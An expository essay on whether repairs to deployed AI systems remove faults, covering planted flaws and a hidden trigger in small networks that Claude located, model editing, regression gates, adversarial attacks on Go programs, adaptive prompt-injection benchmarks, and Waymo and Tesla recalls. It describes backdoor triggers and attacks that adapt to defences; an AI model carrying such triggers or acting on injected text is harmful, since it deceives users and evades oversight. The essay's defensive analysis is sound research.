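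The researchers planted flaws in the networks through the training data. For one set of networks, every training request that broke the rule protecting the jawbone also broke the rule on maximum dose. These networks could do well in training by checking only the maximum dose, and they then missed every request that broke only the jawbone rule. A test drawn from the same data would not have revealed this flaw. Other networks learned an outdated dose threshold, or a hidden trigger that switched off a rule for a narrow range of tumour volumes.

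Nusrat and Nusrat then gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, the four rules and each network's weights, and asked it to find and correct any fault. It had no data and could not run code. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and removed all 16 of these flaws, changing a median of three numbers. Fourteen repairs broke no correct decisions among about 420,000 test requests, and the other two broke 2 and 18. The flaws came from the data, and Claude found most of them in the weights without seeing the data, so the premise that nobody can trace a failure to its cause is false as a general claim.

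The networks could also be repaired without locating the flaw. The researchers fine-tuned them, which means training them further, on 200,000 requests labelled according to the rules. With the original training schedule, this took about three seconds per network and repaired all 18, including the two that Claude had missed. It typically broke three correct decisions, though it changed nearly every weight. However, a physicist cannot read a repair that changes 433 numbers, although they can read one that changes three.

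Both kinds of repair depended on an exact specification. The four rules fit into a few lines of code that give the right answer to any request, so the researchers could define a fault precisely, produce as many correctly labelled examples as they wanted, and check every decision after the repair. Comparing the networks' decisions with the rules exposed every planted flaw in under a second. No such code exists for the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025, because no program can correctly classify replies as encouraging or sycophantic in every possible conversation.

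The small input space mattered too. With eight numbers, each within a known range, a few hundred thousand random requests cover the possibilities fairly well. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 numbers, and no practical number of test images covers more than a tiny fraction of what a camera might show. Even with eight numbers, testing could miss a fault. The trigger affected about one in 400 of the random requests, and Claude found it in only one of the three networks that had it. The researchers could test it thoroughly because they knew where they had put it. Some 20 million further requests to each repaired network showed that 4 of the 16 repairs had broken something after all, though the resulting errors were very rare.

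Without such tests, the same method could have done harm. Claude cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for a verdict. In a third network, it reported a fault that did not exist and changed two numbers to correct it, which made 2,018 right decisions wrong. A mistaken edit to one of the trigger networks left the trigger in place and made another 1,181 right decisions wrong, all on requests that should have gone to a physicist. Claude also missed a fault that the researchers had accidentally introduced into four early networks. Several successful repairs used such large weights that they failed in the 16-bit arithmetic often used to run networks quickly. In most of those cases, the network then sent every request to automated planning.

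It is unclear how far the approach can scale. Nusrat and Nusrat cite an earlier experiment in which another language model, GPT-6 Astra, repaired a network of 171,664 weights that steered a simulated car. But when GPT-6 Astra was given two copies of a language model with 270 million weights, it could not tell which one had been trained to agree with its user. That trained behavior is similar to the fault in GPT-4o, and the model was far smaller than today's chatbots.

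The researchers admit that a few lines of ordinary code would screen these requests perfectly, so nobody needs the network for this task. People train networks for tasks they cannot specify exactly. The essay's premise about specifications is therefore strongest for the systems that matter most, but engineers can specify parts of many of those systems. For example, "Stay stopped while the school bus has its stop arm out" is an exact rule for a car, even though nobody can write an exact rule for recognizing a school bus in a camera image.

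### Retraining and editing language models

Further training can make a language model lose knowledge it had, which researchers call forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted forgetting question by question in nearly 30 cases of further training, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They also corrected for chance, since a model that answered yes-or-no questions at random before and after training would appear to forget 25 per cent of the answers without having known any of them.

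Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting than earlier research had led them to expect. It was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less, the opposite of the pattern You and colleagues saw in image classifiers. However, the two studies measured different things. Harmon and colleagues looked at general training intended to add skills, not at attempts to remove a particular fault. Training models to follow instructions caused more forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge than in other areas. Models trained on a narrow set of programming problems forgot a great deal, and a developer who retrains a model on examples of a single fault may be using similarly narrow data.

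Some of the forgetting may be superficial. A model trained on code sometimes answered a multiple-choice question with a number when the test required a letter. It may have retained the knowledge, but a user who relied on the old behaviour would still have lost it. A common remedy, blending the old weights with the new, did not reliably help.

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid retraining by changing only the weights that hold a particular fact. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such edits change a model's answers reliably. The researchers used three methods to give a language model with 8 billion weights 1,000 new answers, then questioned it in two ways. After editing with RLEdit, one of the three methods, the model gave the new answer to 72.5 per cent of open questions. When offered the old and new answers side by side, it chose the new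 one only 41.9 per cent of the time, up from 33.7 per cent before editing. The usual tests would therefore have passed an edit that barely changed which answer the model chose when offered both.

This is good evidence for the essay's warning that a fault may survive a repair and reappear when someone rewords the question. It doesn't show that every edit is shallow, since with another method, AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to 78 per cent of open questions and chose it 79.4 per cent of the time. But AlphaEdit lowered the model's scores on general tests as the edits accumulated, and its edits were hard to reverse cleanly. When Gu and colleagues overwrote the 1,000 answers with false ones and then restored the right ones, the model chose the right ones only 56.8 per cent of the time.

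A company that patches a model for years needs edits that can accumulate safely, and newer methods have made progress on this. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) and *HiEdit* (2026) both report that older methods damage a model's general abilities over thousands of edits. Each introduces a method that preserves those abilities better, and with HiEdit most scores stayed close to the original after 10,000 edits. In both cases, the developers tested their own method. Scores on general tests also do not show whether the edits themselves took hold, which was the question Gu and colleagues asked.

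Some repairs aim to remove something from a model, such as a private text it has memorized and can recite. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a demanding test of such removals. After each edit, the researchers test whether the model can still use the same words in other contexts, whether its predictions on random text have shifted, and whether its general scores have fallen. They then make 100 edits in a row without restoring the original weights, and check whether the earlier removals have held.

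### A patch that has to pass a regression gate

Companies cannot wait for a method without side effects, so some accept that a patch may break things and refuse to release it only if it breaks too much. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an industrial team did this with TuringThinker-7B, a language model already in use. ("Brownfield" is a builder's term for a site that already has something on it.) The model was weak at competitive programming problems, and the team wanted to improve it without making it worse at other tasks.

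A language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so the team counted a problem as a lasting failure only if the model failed all nine attempts, made in three runs of three. The team then generated new problems that required the same techniques as the failed ones, had a stronger model solve them, and used the solutions to replace lower-quality examples in the training data. The patch contained 9,697 examples, about 1.5 per cent of the data on code.

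To pass the gate, a patch had to raise the model's scores on two programming tests without lowering its score on either of two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, by more than one point. In a controlled trial with a smaller patch of 3,412 examples, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 12.6 to 15.2 per cent on one programming test and from 42.6 to 48.8 per cent on the other. The second gain is stronger evidence because the team had not used that test to choose the failures. The AIME score rose by more than four points and the MATH score fell by a third of a point, so the patch passed.

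This is better practice than releasing a patch and waiting for complaints, but by the definition used here it improved the model and did not repair it. The model still failed most problems on the first programming test and about half on the second. The evidence also comes from one family of models and one subject, programming, where a computer can check answers by running the code.

The gate also has weaknesses. It compares total scores, so the small fall in MATH could mean that the model lost a few answers, or that it lost many and gained nearly as many others. Counting the negative flips would show which happened. The team ran each programming test 16 times to average out chance but each mathematics test only three times, so it measured the gains more carefully than the losses. The gate also can't detect damage to abilities it doesn't test. If the patch had made the model ruder or worse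 at history, neither mathematics test would have shown it. Adding more tests would not fully solve this, because no gate can test for a failure that nobody has seen yet.

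## Why fixing failures one at a time leaves the rare ones

Since no test covers a failure that nobody has seen, many companies let failures turn up in use. They log each one, retrain the model on that case or similar ones, release the new version and wait for the next report. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA argue that a company should not rely on this as its main way of maintaining a system. They accept that urgent incidents need quick patches. But they argue that the remaining failures get harder to find, so a company that fixes them one at a time may need an impractically long time to reach the last ones.

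### The coupon collector's problem

People who collect picture cards, one to a packet, run into the same difficulty. Nearly all of the first few packets contain a new card. But a collector who is missing only one of the 100 cards has to buy another 100 packets, on average, to find it.

In Chang and colleagues' model, the cards are M scenarios in which a newly released system would fail. Each round, one scenario comes up at random, each equally likely. If engineers have not yet fixed it, the system fails, and they try to fix it, succeeding with probability p_R (R for "reactive"). If they don't succeed, the scenario stays unfixed at least until it comes up again.

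Suppose they have already fixed r scenarios. The chance that the next round brings up one of the others is (M − r)/M, and the chance that they then fix it is p_R. The average wait for the next fix is therefore

M / ((M − r) × p_R)

rounds. Adding up these waits, from r = 0 to r = M − 1, gives the expected number of rounds to fix everything:

(M / p_R) × H_M, where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/M.

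Suppose the scenarios fall into K groups of equal size, and the failures in each group share a cause. When a failure occurs, engineers try to fix its whole group, including scenarios that have not come up yet, and succeed with probability p_P (P for "proactive"). The same reasoning, with groups in place of scenarios, gives (K / p_P) × H_K rounds.

In an example with 1,000 scenarios in 50 groups of 20, a patch for a single case succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a repair of a whole group only 45 per cent. The harmonic numbers H_1000 and H_50 are about 7.49 and 4.50, so patching single cases takes about 8,300 rounds and repairing groups about 500. Group repair would still be faster if it succeeded only 3 per cent of the time.

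Most of the 8,300 rounds go on waiting for the last few failures. Engineers fix the first 500 scenarios in about 770 rounds, but the last ten take about 3,250, and the very last takes 1,111. With the same numbers, the model gives these averages:

| | Patching single cases | Repairing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to fix 90 per cent of scenarios | 2,560 | 255 |
| Rounds to fix everything | 8,300 | 500 |
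| Attempted repairs | 1,111 | 111 |
| Largest backlog of known, unfixed failures | 39 | 22 |

Chang and colleagues exaggerate the difference in labour by treating each round as a full cycle of analysis, retraining and release. In the later rounds the system mostly encounters scenarios it already handles, so the engineers usually have nothing to repair. If work is measured by attempted repairs, patching takes ten times as much as group repair, rather than 17 times, and repairing a group probably takes more work than patching one case. Group repair also has the larger backlog at first (22 failures against 9 after 100 rounds), because more of its attempts fail.

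### Whether engineers know the groups

Engineers can repair failures as a group only if they know which ones belong together. Chang and colleagues propose to work this out before any failure occurs, by using written requirements, such as a driver's handbook, to map the conditions a system must handle. They call this map a test space. If a car failed to stop for a fire engine parked across a motorway at night, engineers would look up the relevant conditions, such as giving way to public-service vehicles, taking care around flashing lights and driving in poor visibility. They would then improve the car's handling of each condition, using many examples besides fire engines.

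Nobody has shown that this works. The paper is a position paper with no experiment, so the success rate of a group repair is an assumption. It also lists six open problems, including how to find all the relevant conditions and how to decide whether a weakness requires more data or a different training method.

Repairing failures in groups can take longer than patching them one at a time if the grouping is poor. If the 1,000 scenarios have 1,000 separate causes, each group repair fixes only one scenario at best and still succeeds only 45 per cent of the time. Group repair then takes about 16,600 rounds, twice as many as ordinary patching. In this extreme case, Chang and colleagues' formula gives a larger backlog than with patching whenever group repairs succeed less often than patches, although they write that the backlog would be no worse.

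### Regressions

The model also leaves out the possibility that an update breaks something that worked before. Chang and colleagues say this simplification affects both methods equally, but that is doubtful, because a repair aimed at a whole group may well be a bigger change than a patch for one case. In You and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers, repairs that changed a network more tended to correct more errors but also to introduce more new ones.

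However, group repair can tolerate more regressions because each attempt removes more failures. In the example, an attempted patch removes 0.9 failures on average, and an attempted group repair removes 9 (45 per cent of 20). If every attempt also broke one scenario that the system used to handle, each patch attempt would add 0.1 failures on average, while each group repair attempt would still remove 8. The two methods would perform equally well only if a group repair broke about ten times as many scenarios as a patch, and nobody has measured this for a deployed driving system or chatbot.

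### Unequal frequencies

The most important simplification is treating all failures as equally common. In practice, some are far more common than others, which makes the last failure even harder to find. But it also means that a company finds the most common failures first, and these may account for most of the harm.

Suppose a driving system has ten failures that each occur once in 1,000 trips, and 10,000 failures that each occur once in 10 million trips. The risk per trip is

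10 × 1/1,000 + 10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.011.

Fixing the ten common failures removes 0.010 of this, or about 91 per cent, but only reduces the number of unfixed failures from 10,010 to 10,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would probably encounter all ten on its first day. Patching single cases is a very good policy at this stage, although its success would barely show in a count of unfixed failures.

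After that, patching failures one at a time achieves very little. The fleet still has about ten failures a day, nearly all of them new, and each patch removes only a ten-thousandth of the remaining risk. If engineers patched every failure perfectly on the day it occurred, they would make about 3,000 patches in the first year and reduce the rate from ten failures a day to seven. Finding all the failures would take about 27 years. But if the rare failures fell into 50 groups of 200, and engineers could repair a whole group as soon as one member appeared, they would finish in a little over three weeks.

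Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are. One failure in 1,000 trips is a nuisance if it is a missed turning, but would rule the system out if it is a collision. The rare failures may also be more serious than the common ones, in which case a 91 per cent drop in the number of failures would reduce harm by less than 91 per cent.

### When patching is enough

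Chang and colleagues list several conditions under which patching observed failures may be enough. The possible failures may be few enough to list. They may share no causes, so there are no groups to repair. Repairing a group may also be so much harder than patching a single case that it cancels the benefit of needing fewer rounds. For closed tasks, such as detecting a fixed set of objects, good training and test data may already cover the cases the system will encounter.

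Some systems have vague or shifting goals. A program that generates internet memes is supposed to produce whatever people will share this month, and no handbook defines that, so users' reactions may be the best guide. The company will still face a long list of rare failures, but it has no requirements to use in grouping them.

Driving fits none of these descriptions well, because the failures are numerous, the rules of the road are written down, and many failures plausibly share causes. It is therefore a natural test of the argument, and Chang and colleagues give a driving example.

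### The fire engine and the school bus

In 2023 a car drove into a parked fire engine that had its lights on, and a person died. Chang and colleagues infer from the lack of later reports of such crashes that the maker probably patched that scenario. In 2025, they write, the same system had a potentially fatal crash involving a parked school bus. They consider the two cases functionally identical and think the patch dealt with fire engines but not the general problem of public-service vehicles stopped in traffic with people nearby.

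The cited news reports give this claim little support. According to ABC7 News' *Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash in Walnut Creek* (2023), the car was a Tesla on Autopilot, and the crash killed its driver and injured four firefighters. The article mentions no patch. FOX 5 DC's *Feds suspect Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash* identifies the car as a 2014 Model S.

The 2025 event was a demonstration with child-sized dummies. Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, reports that the Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), organized it using a new Model Y running that software, a different product from Autopilot. The Dawn Project (2025) says in a press release that the car passed the stopped bus and hit the dummy in all eight runs. According to Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis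 Safe for U.S. Roads?* (2025), once the car was accelerating to 25 mph, the bus driver switched on the flashing lights and extended the stop arm, and a volunteer put the dummy in the car's path. Dnistran adds that the car braked to a full stop, but too late, and that some viewers doubted whether a human driver could have stopped in time.

The demonstration is some evidence that this version of the software handled school buses badly, but weak evidence that an earlier patch failed to generalize. The two cars ran different products, and nobody has established that there was a patch. The failures also differed, since one car hit a parked vehicle and the other drove past one and hit a figure crossing the road.

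Crashes into parked fire engines would have made a better example on their own. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that Autopilot was engaged when a Tesla ran into a stationary fire engine with its lights on in 2018. Tesla released an update to improve the detection of emergency lights in the dark in 2021, two years before the crash that Chang and colleagues cite. If the car in that crash had received the update, the failure persisted despite a direct attempt to fix it, and the example would not depend on generalizing to school buses. Waymo's school-bus recall is stronger evidence about repair than either Tesla crash, because the company had to report both the fault and the remedy to NHTSA.

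### When an opponent looks for the failures

The failures discussed so far happen by chance, but an attacker can choose which one to cause, so its natural frequency is almost irrelevant. In the fleet example, a failure that occurs by chance once in 10 million trips hardly matters, but someone who learns how to cause it might do so on every trip. Fixing the ten common failures removes 91 per cent of the accidental risk but leaves the attacker 10,000 others to choose from.

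Researchers have studied this contest in Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 2022 a team found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which normally plays far better than people. Their attacking program, which loses to human amateurs, got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a trick that human players could also learn.

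Go looked like a favourable place to repair such a flaw. The rules allow an attacker only a limited set of moves, and people can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid losing a ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The program then resisted the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won most games again with a slightly different ring.
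- The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. Each new version reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds, given a modest amount of search through possible moves. The final version still lost to new ones.
- They built a Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type was to blame. It lost to ring attacks as well.

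The nine-round defence made attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched moderately, but only 4 per cent when the defender searched eight times as much. Another, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing power, won 42 per cent against very deep search. The earlier repairs held because examples of the old attacks stayed in the training data, so the regressions that Chang and colleagues leave out of their model were not the main problem here.

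The problem was how the failures were grouped. Nearly all the successful attacks used a ring of stones, so the researchers knew which group of failures they were dealing with and had plenty of examples, yet training the program on some rings did not protect it from others. KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the research. Rings differ in size, in how solidly they connect, in what lies inside them and in how close each neighbouring group is to capture, and these features can combine in a huge number of ways. The program meets few rings when it practises against itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. Each variation may therefore need its own training, even if a person would see them all as one kind of mistake. In Chang and colleagues' terms, the number of groups K depends on how the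 network learns, and engineers who group failures by apparent similarity may badly underestimate it.

Training aimed at the whole group still helped. In a comment quoted in *Go has been un-solved*, Wu reported that KataGo's judgement of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months, after he started a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from such positions. A manual patch fixed a different weakness, which involved passing, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. They thought that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

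In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues presented a Go network that combines the older design with transformer layers, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. It cut the ring attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. They measured this on 24 games supplied by the attack's discoverers. They did not train a new attacker against their network, which is the test that the earlier defences failed.

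*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a language model together with an attacker that keeps adapting to it. Attacks that adjust to their target succeeded 45 to 62 per cent of the time against the original model and 7 to 25 per cent of the time against the new one. In prompt injection, the attacker also has the advantage of acting after the defence is in place. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites its attacks to get past whatever defence it faces, can start again after developers retrain a filter. The defences that held up best against it restricted which sources an agent may use for the details of its actions, rather than trying to recognize malicious text.

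## Whether updates to deployed systems removed the fault

Researchers can test a retrained Go program by having a new attacker play against it and counting the games it loses, but nobody can run such a test on a fleet of cars on public roads. Evidence of whether an update to the cars worked has to come from police citations, school bus cameras, company filings and regulators' letters, which take months to build up. Waymo's public record is unusually full because vehicle law requires the company to report safety defects and many of the school buses its cars drove past had cameras.

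### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near pupils getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

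In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo dates the first known case of the fault to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. In October its engineers analysed a rise in such passes and traced the fault to the software released in August, which sometimes classified its own stopped car as being in the bus's way. The corrected software had reached all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. On 2 December Waymo decided to file a recall. It attributed 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

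The faulty August software cannot explain every incident. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin alone by 1 December. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the Atlanta school district had reported six cases since May, three months before the August release. Either Waymo had not finished matching incidents to causes, or more than one fault caused its cars to pass stopped school buses. If there were several faults, an update could fully correct the August one and some cars would still pass buses. Waymo's remedy did include other improvements to how its cars behave around buses.

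The Austin school district was well placed to see what the update did, as it has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo began releasing the new software on 5 November and told the district that day that updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had followed, and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

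Those five violations were weak evidence that the fix had failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have been running the old software. The later violations are stronger evidence because they happened after the installation ended. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought Austin's total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video of the 19 December incident, which seems to show the car slowing without stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. Atlanta's count had risen to nine by late January, according to Blad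 (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Waymo said that none of the Austin events had involved a collision.

Since the same cameras were running before and after the update, Austin's figures allow a rough comparison. The district counted 19 violations in about the first 13 weeks of the school year, then five in about five weeks of term up to 12 January. At the old rate, it would have counted about seven in that second period. If the rate had not changed, a count of five or fewer would still occur about a quarter of the time. The figures are therefore consistent with a modest improvement or none, but not with a complete repair if the failure class is defined as the car passing a stopped school bus.

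### The car that stopped and asked for help

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by NTSB accident investigators on the 12 January violation, suggests one reason why the remedy fell short. An empty Waymo car met a bus that was picking up pupils from the other side of an undivided road, and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

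The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. On the facts it gives, though, the car did not make the mistake Waymo corrected in November. The car stopped, and its software did not determine on its own that it was in the way. It went on because the system let a person many miles away overrule the stop, and that person was wrong. If Waymo defines the type of failure as software prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped, this incident doesn't count and the remedy may have worked. A parent at the bus stop would define the failure by what the car did, and by that definition the remedy failed.

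Software could still have prevented this pass. The car's software was uncertain enough to request help from a remote agent, and engineers could program it to keep the car stopped for as long as it was uncertain, whatever the agent replied, though some cars would then block traffic behind buses that had finished loading. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria that the car or the agent used to decide that the car could proceed.

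### What the recall query can establish

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo cars, to assess whether the November 2025 remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed. Engadget quotes the agency as saying it did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The filing mentions a large number of reported incidents, but the total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post whose author read the filing.

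A majority after the remedy sounds damning, but it is a statement about counts, and the periods before and after may differ in length, in the number of cars and in how carefully people were looking. Write n₀ and n₁ for the incidents before and after the remedy, and E₀ and E₁ for the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus in each period. The remedy reduced the failure rate if

n₁/E₁ < n₀/E₀,

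which can be true even when n₁ is larger than n₀.

The length of the periods probably matters most. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the remedy and the query. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NHTSA counted 40 incidents in nine weeks of term before the remedy and 60 in 36 weeks of term after it. The weekly number would then have fallen by more than 60 per cent, from 4.4 to 1.7, even though most incidents came after the remedy.

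Waymo's own reply weakens this defence. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, all 60 happened between mid-November and March, in about 12 weeks of term. That is five a week, slightly more than before the update. So if Waymo is right that the cars have improved since March, they improved little or not at all in the first months after the update. This conclusion would be wrong only if many of the later incidents drew no citation, which would make Waymo's record since March less impressive.

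Fleet growth is a smaller factor. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 cars of this generation in December 2025 and 3,871 in June 2026, an increase of 26 per cent. That increase could turn an even split into a small majority, but not a large one unless each car was also driving much more, or driving more often where school buses stop.

Better reporting is harder to judge as an explanation. Up to late January, the two school districts' records contain about 25 incidents from before the remedy's rollout ended and about eight from after. If NHTSA counted all of them, it must also have found nearly 20 others from after the remedy date. These may have happened later in 2026, in other cities, or on streets where only Waymo's own sensors recorded them. NHTSA's letter of December 2025 required Waymo to report every instance it knew of in which a car had passed a loading bus, including buses that were only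 starting to extend the stop arm, whether or not the police had issued a citation. That requirement should have turned up old incidents as well as new ones, whereas publicity would mostly have added new ones.

### Per mile or per bus

The number of violations per mile would not show whether the remedy worked. Waymo began driverless rides on California freeways in November 2025, the same month it finished the school-bus remedy. School buses do not load pupils on freeways, so freeway miles would have lowered the rate even if the cars behaved no better around buses. The summer holidays would have had the same effect. A company's count can also rise while its rate falls, because its fleet is growing. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road,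 while crashes per million miles were falling.

The useful figure is the number of passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, for each version of the software. A fair comparison would need encounters from the same cities and the same method of detecting passes, such as a review of the cars' own recordings. It would also have to count passes that a remote agent approved. Waymo has not published this rate, but the data very probably exist. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the fleet handles thousands of such encounters every week. At that volume, a few months of the school term would be enough to show whether the November update had made much difference.

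The company has preferred to compare its cars with human drivers, but a car can do better than careless drivers and still have the fault it was recalled for. Peña said that the November updates had brought its performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). That may be true, as Austin has issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers of all kinds, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus.

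Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said for comparison that about 98 per cent of people who got one citation in the autumn term did not get a second. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a fleet meets far more buses than any single driver does. But it is otherwise quite fair, because all the cars run the same software and a company that promises to learn from each failure is asking people to treat its fleet as one driver that learns.

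### Flooded roads

Waymo first responded to the flooding problem with a restriction on 20 April 2026, which kept its cars away from faster roads where and when flooding was likely. This kind of restriction ought to be the most dependable sort of update, because the car needs no new skill and only has to avoid those roads.

The restriction did not keep Waymo's robotaxis out of floodwater. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because the cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restriction covered "higher-speed" roads and the weather Waymo expected, and the May floods may have involved slower roads or unexpected weather. A restriction depends on the company predicting where the failure will occur. If it is too narrow, the cars can still fail on roads it doesn't cover,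 because it hasn't made them any better at handling floods. Pausing operations requires no such prediction, but it leaves riders without the service.

When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it listed the final remedy as not supplied and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report. The recall had by then been "applied" to every affected car, but until Waymo supplies a final remedy, there is no attempted repair to assess.

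### Construction zones on freeways

The freeway recall gives the clearest evidence about an attempted repair, because Waymo stopped the service, changed the software and resumed the service, and then the same kind of failure happened again.

According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it calls operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction. These failures differed from those in Phoenix, where the cars had missed signs for work that was planned and public, and a better list of closures might have kept them out. The Bay Area cars failed to recognize the construction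 zone, or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, and a better list would not correct either problem.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it understood the causes. The software it installed from 16 June was meant to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also made operational changes, including giving remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered a zone. By the definitions used here, this was a serious attempt at a repair because Waymo restored the function, starting to return cars to freeways on 25 June. In August it expanded its service area in California.

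*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then halted commercial freeway rides in every market but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said that the recent construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

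Whether the June software did any good depends heavily on how one counts:

| | Before the June software | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars known to have entered construction zones | 13 | 3 |
| Dates on which this happened | 3 | 1 |
| Approximate period | Six months from the start of California freeway service | Four months from the return to freeways |

The failure became much rarer when counted by the number of cars involved, but the number of dates on which it happened fell only from one every two months to one in four months, which could easily be luck. Dates are the better guide because all the cars run the same software. When one misreads a set of cones, the next car to arrive is likely to misread it too, so seven entries on one day are closer to one failure than to seven. The public record is also incomplete, since Waymo's report refers to "other events" that it does not describe. In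 addition, the cars were off some freeways for part of the earlier period.

The software may well have reduced the failure rate, but it did not eliminate this type of failure. Four months without a publicized incident did not show that it had, because if a failure was uncommon to begin with, a company should expect a period without incidents after resuming service even if the repair is poor.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

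Tesla's December 2023 recall was meant to keep drivers attentive, so its success depends on people as well as software. When NHTSA opened a query into the recall four months later, it cited at least 20 crashes in cars that had already received the update. Like the school-bus count, this number doesn't show whether an update made the cars safer. That would require knowing how far the recalled cars drove on Autopilot before and after the update.

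NHTSA's other finding is more telling because it doesn't require a denominator. The agency found no detectable change in the warnings when the cabin camera was covered, although the camera was meant to check the driver's attention. This suggests that, under the test conditions, the camera was not affecting the warnings and the car was still relying on the steering wheel. The test shows that one component was not working as expected, though not that the rest of the remedy was useless. A few drives could show this, whereas crash statistics would take years.

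Engineers could usefully run a similar test on Waymo's new software by putting a car in front of a bus with its stop arm out and varying the light, the road layout and the remote agent's answer. The tests in the Austin car park did part of this, but the further violations suggest that seven parked buses did not reproduce whatever was going wrong on the street.

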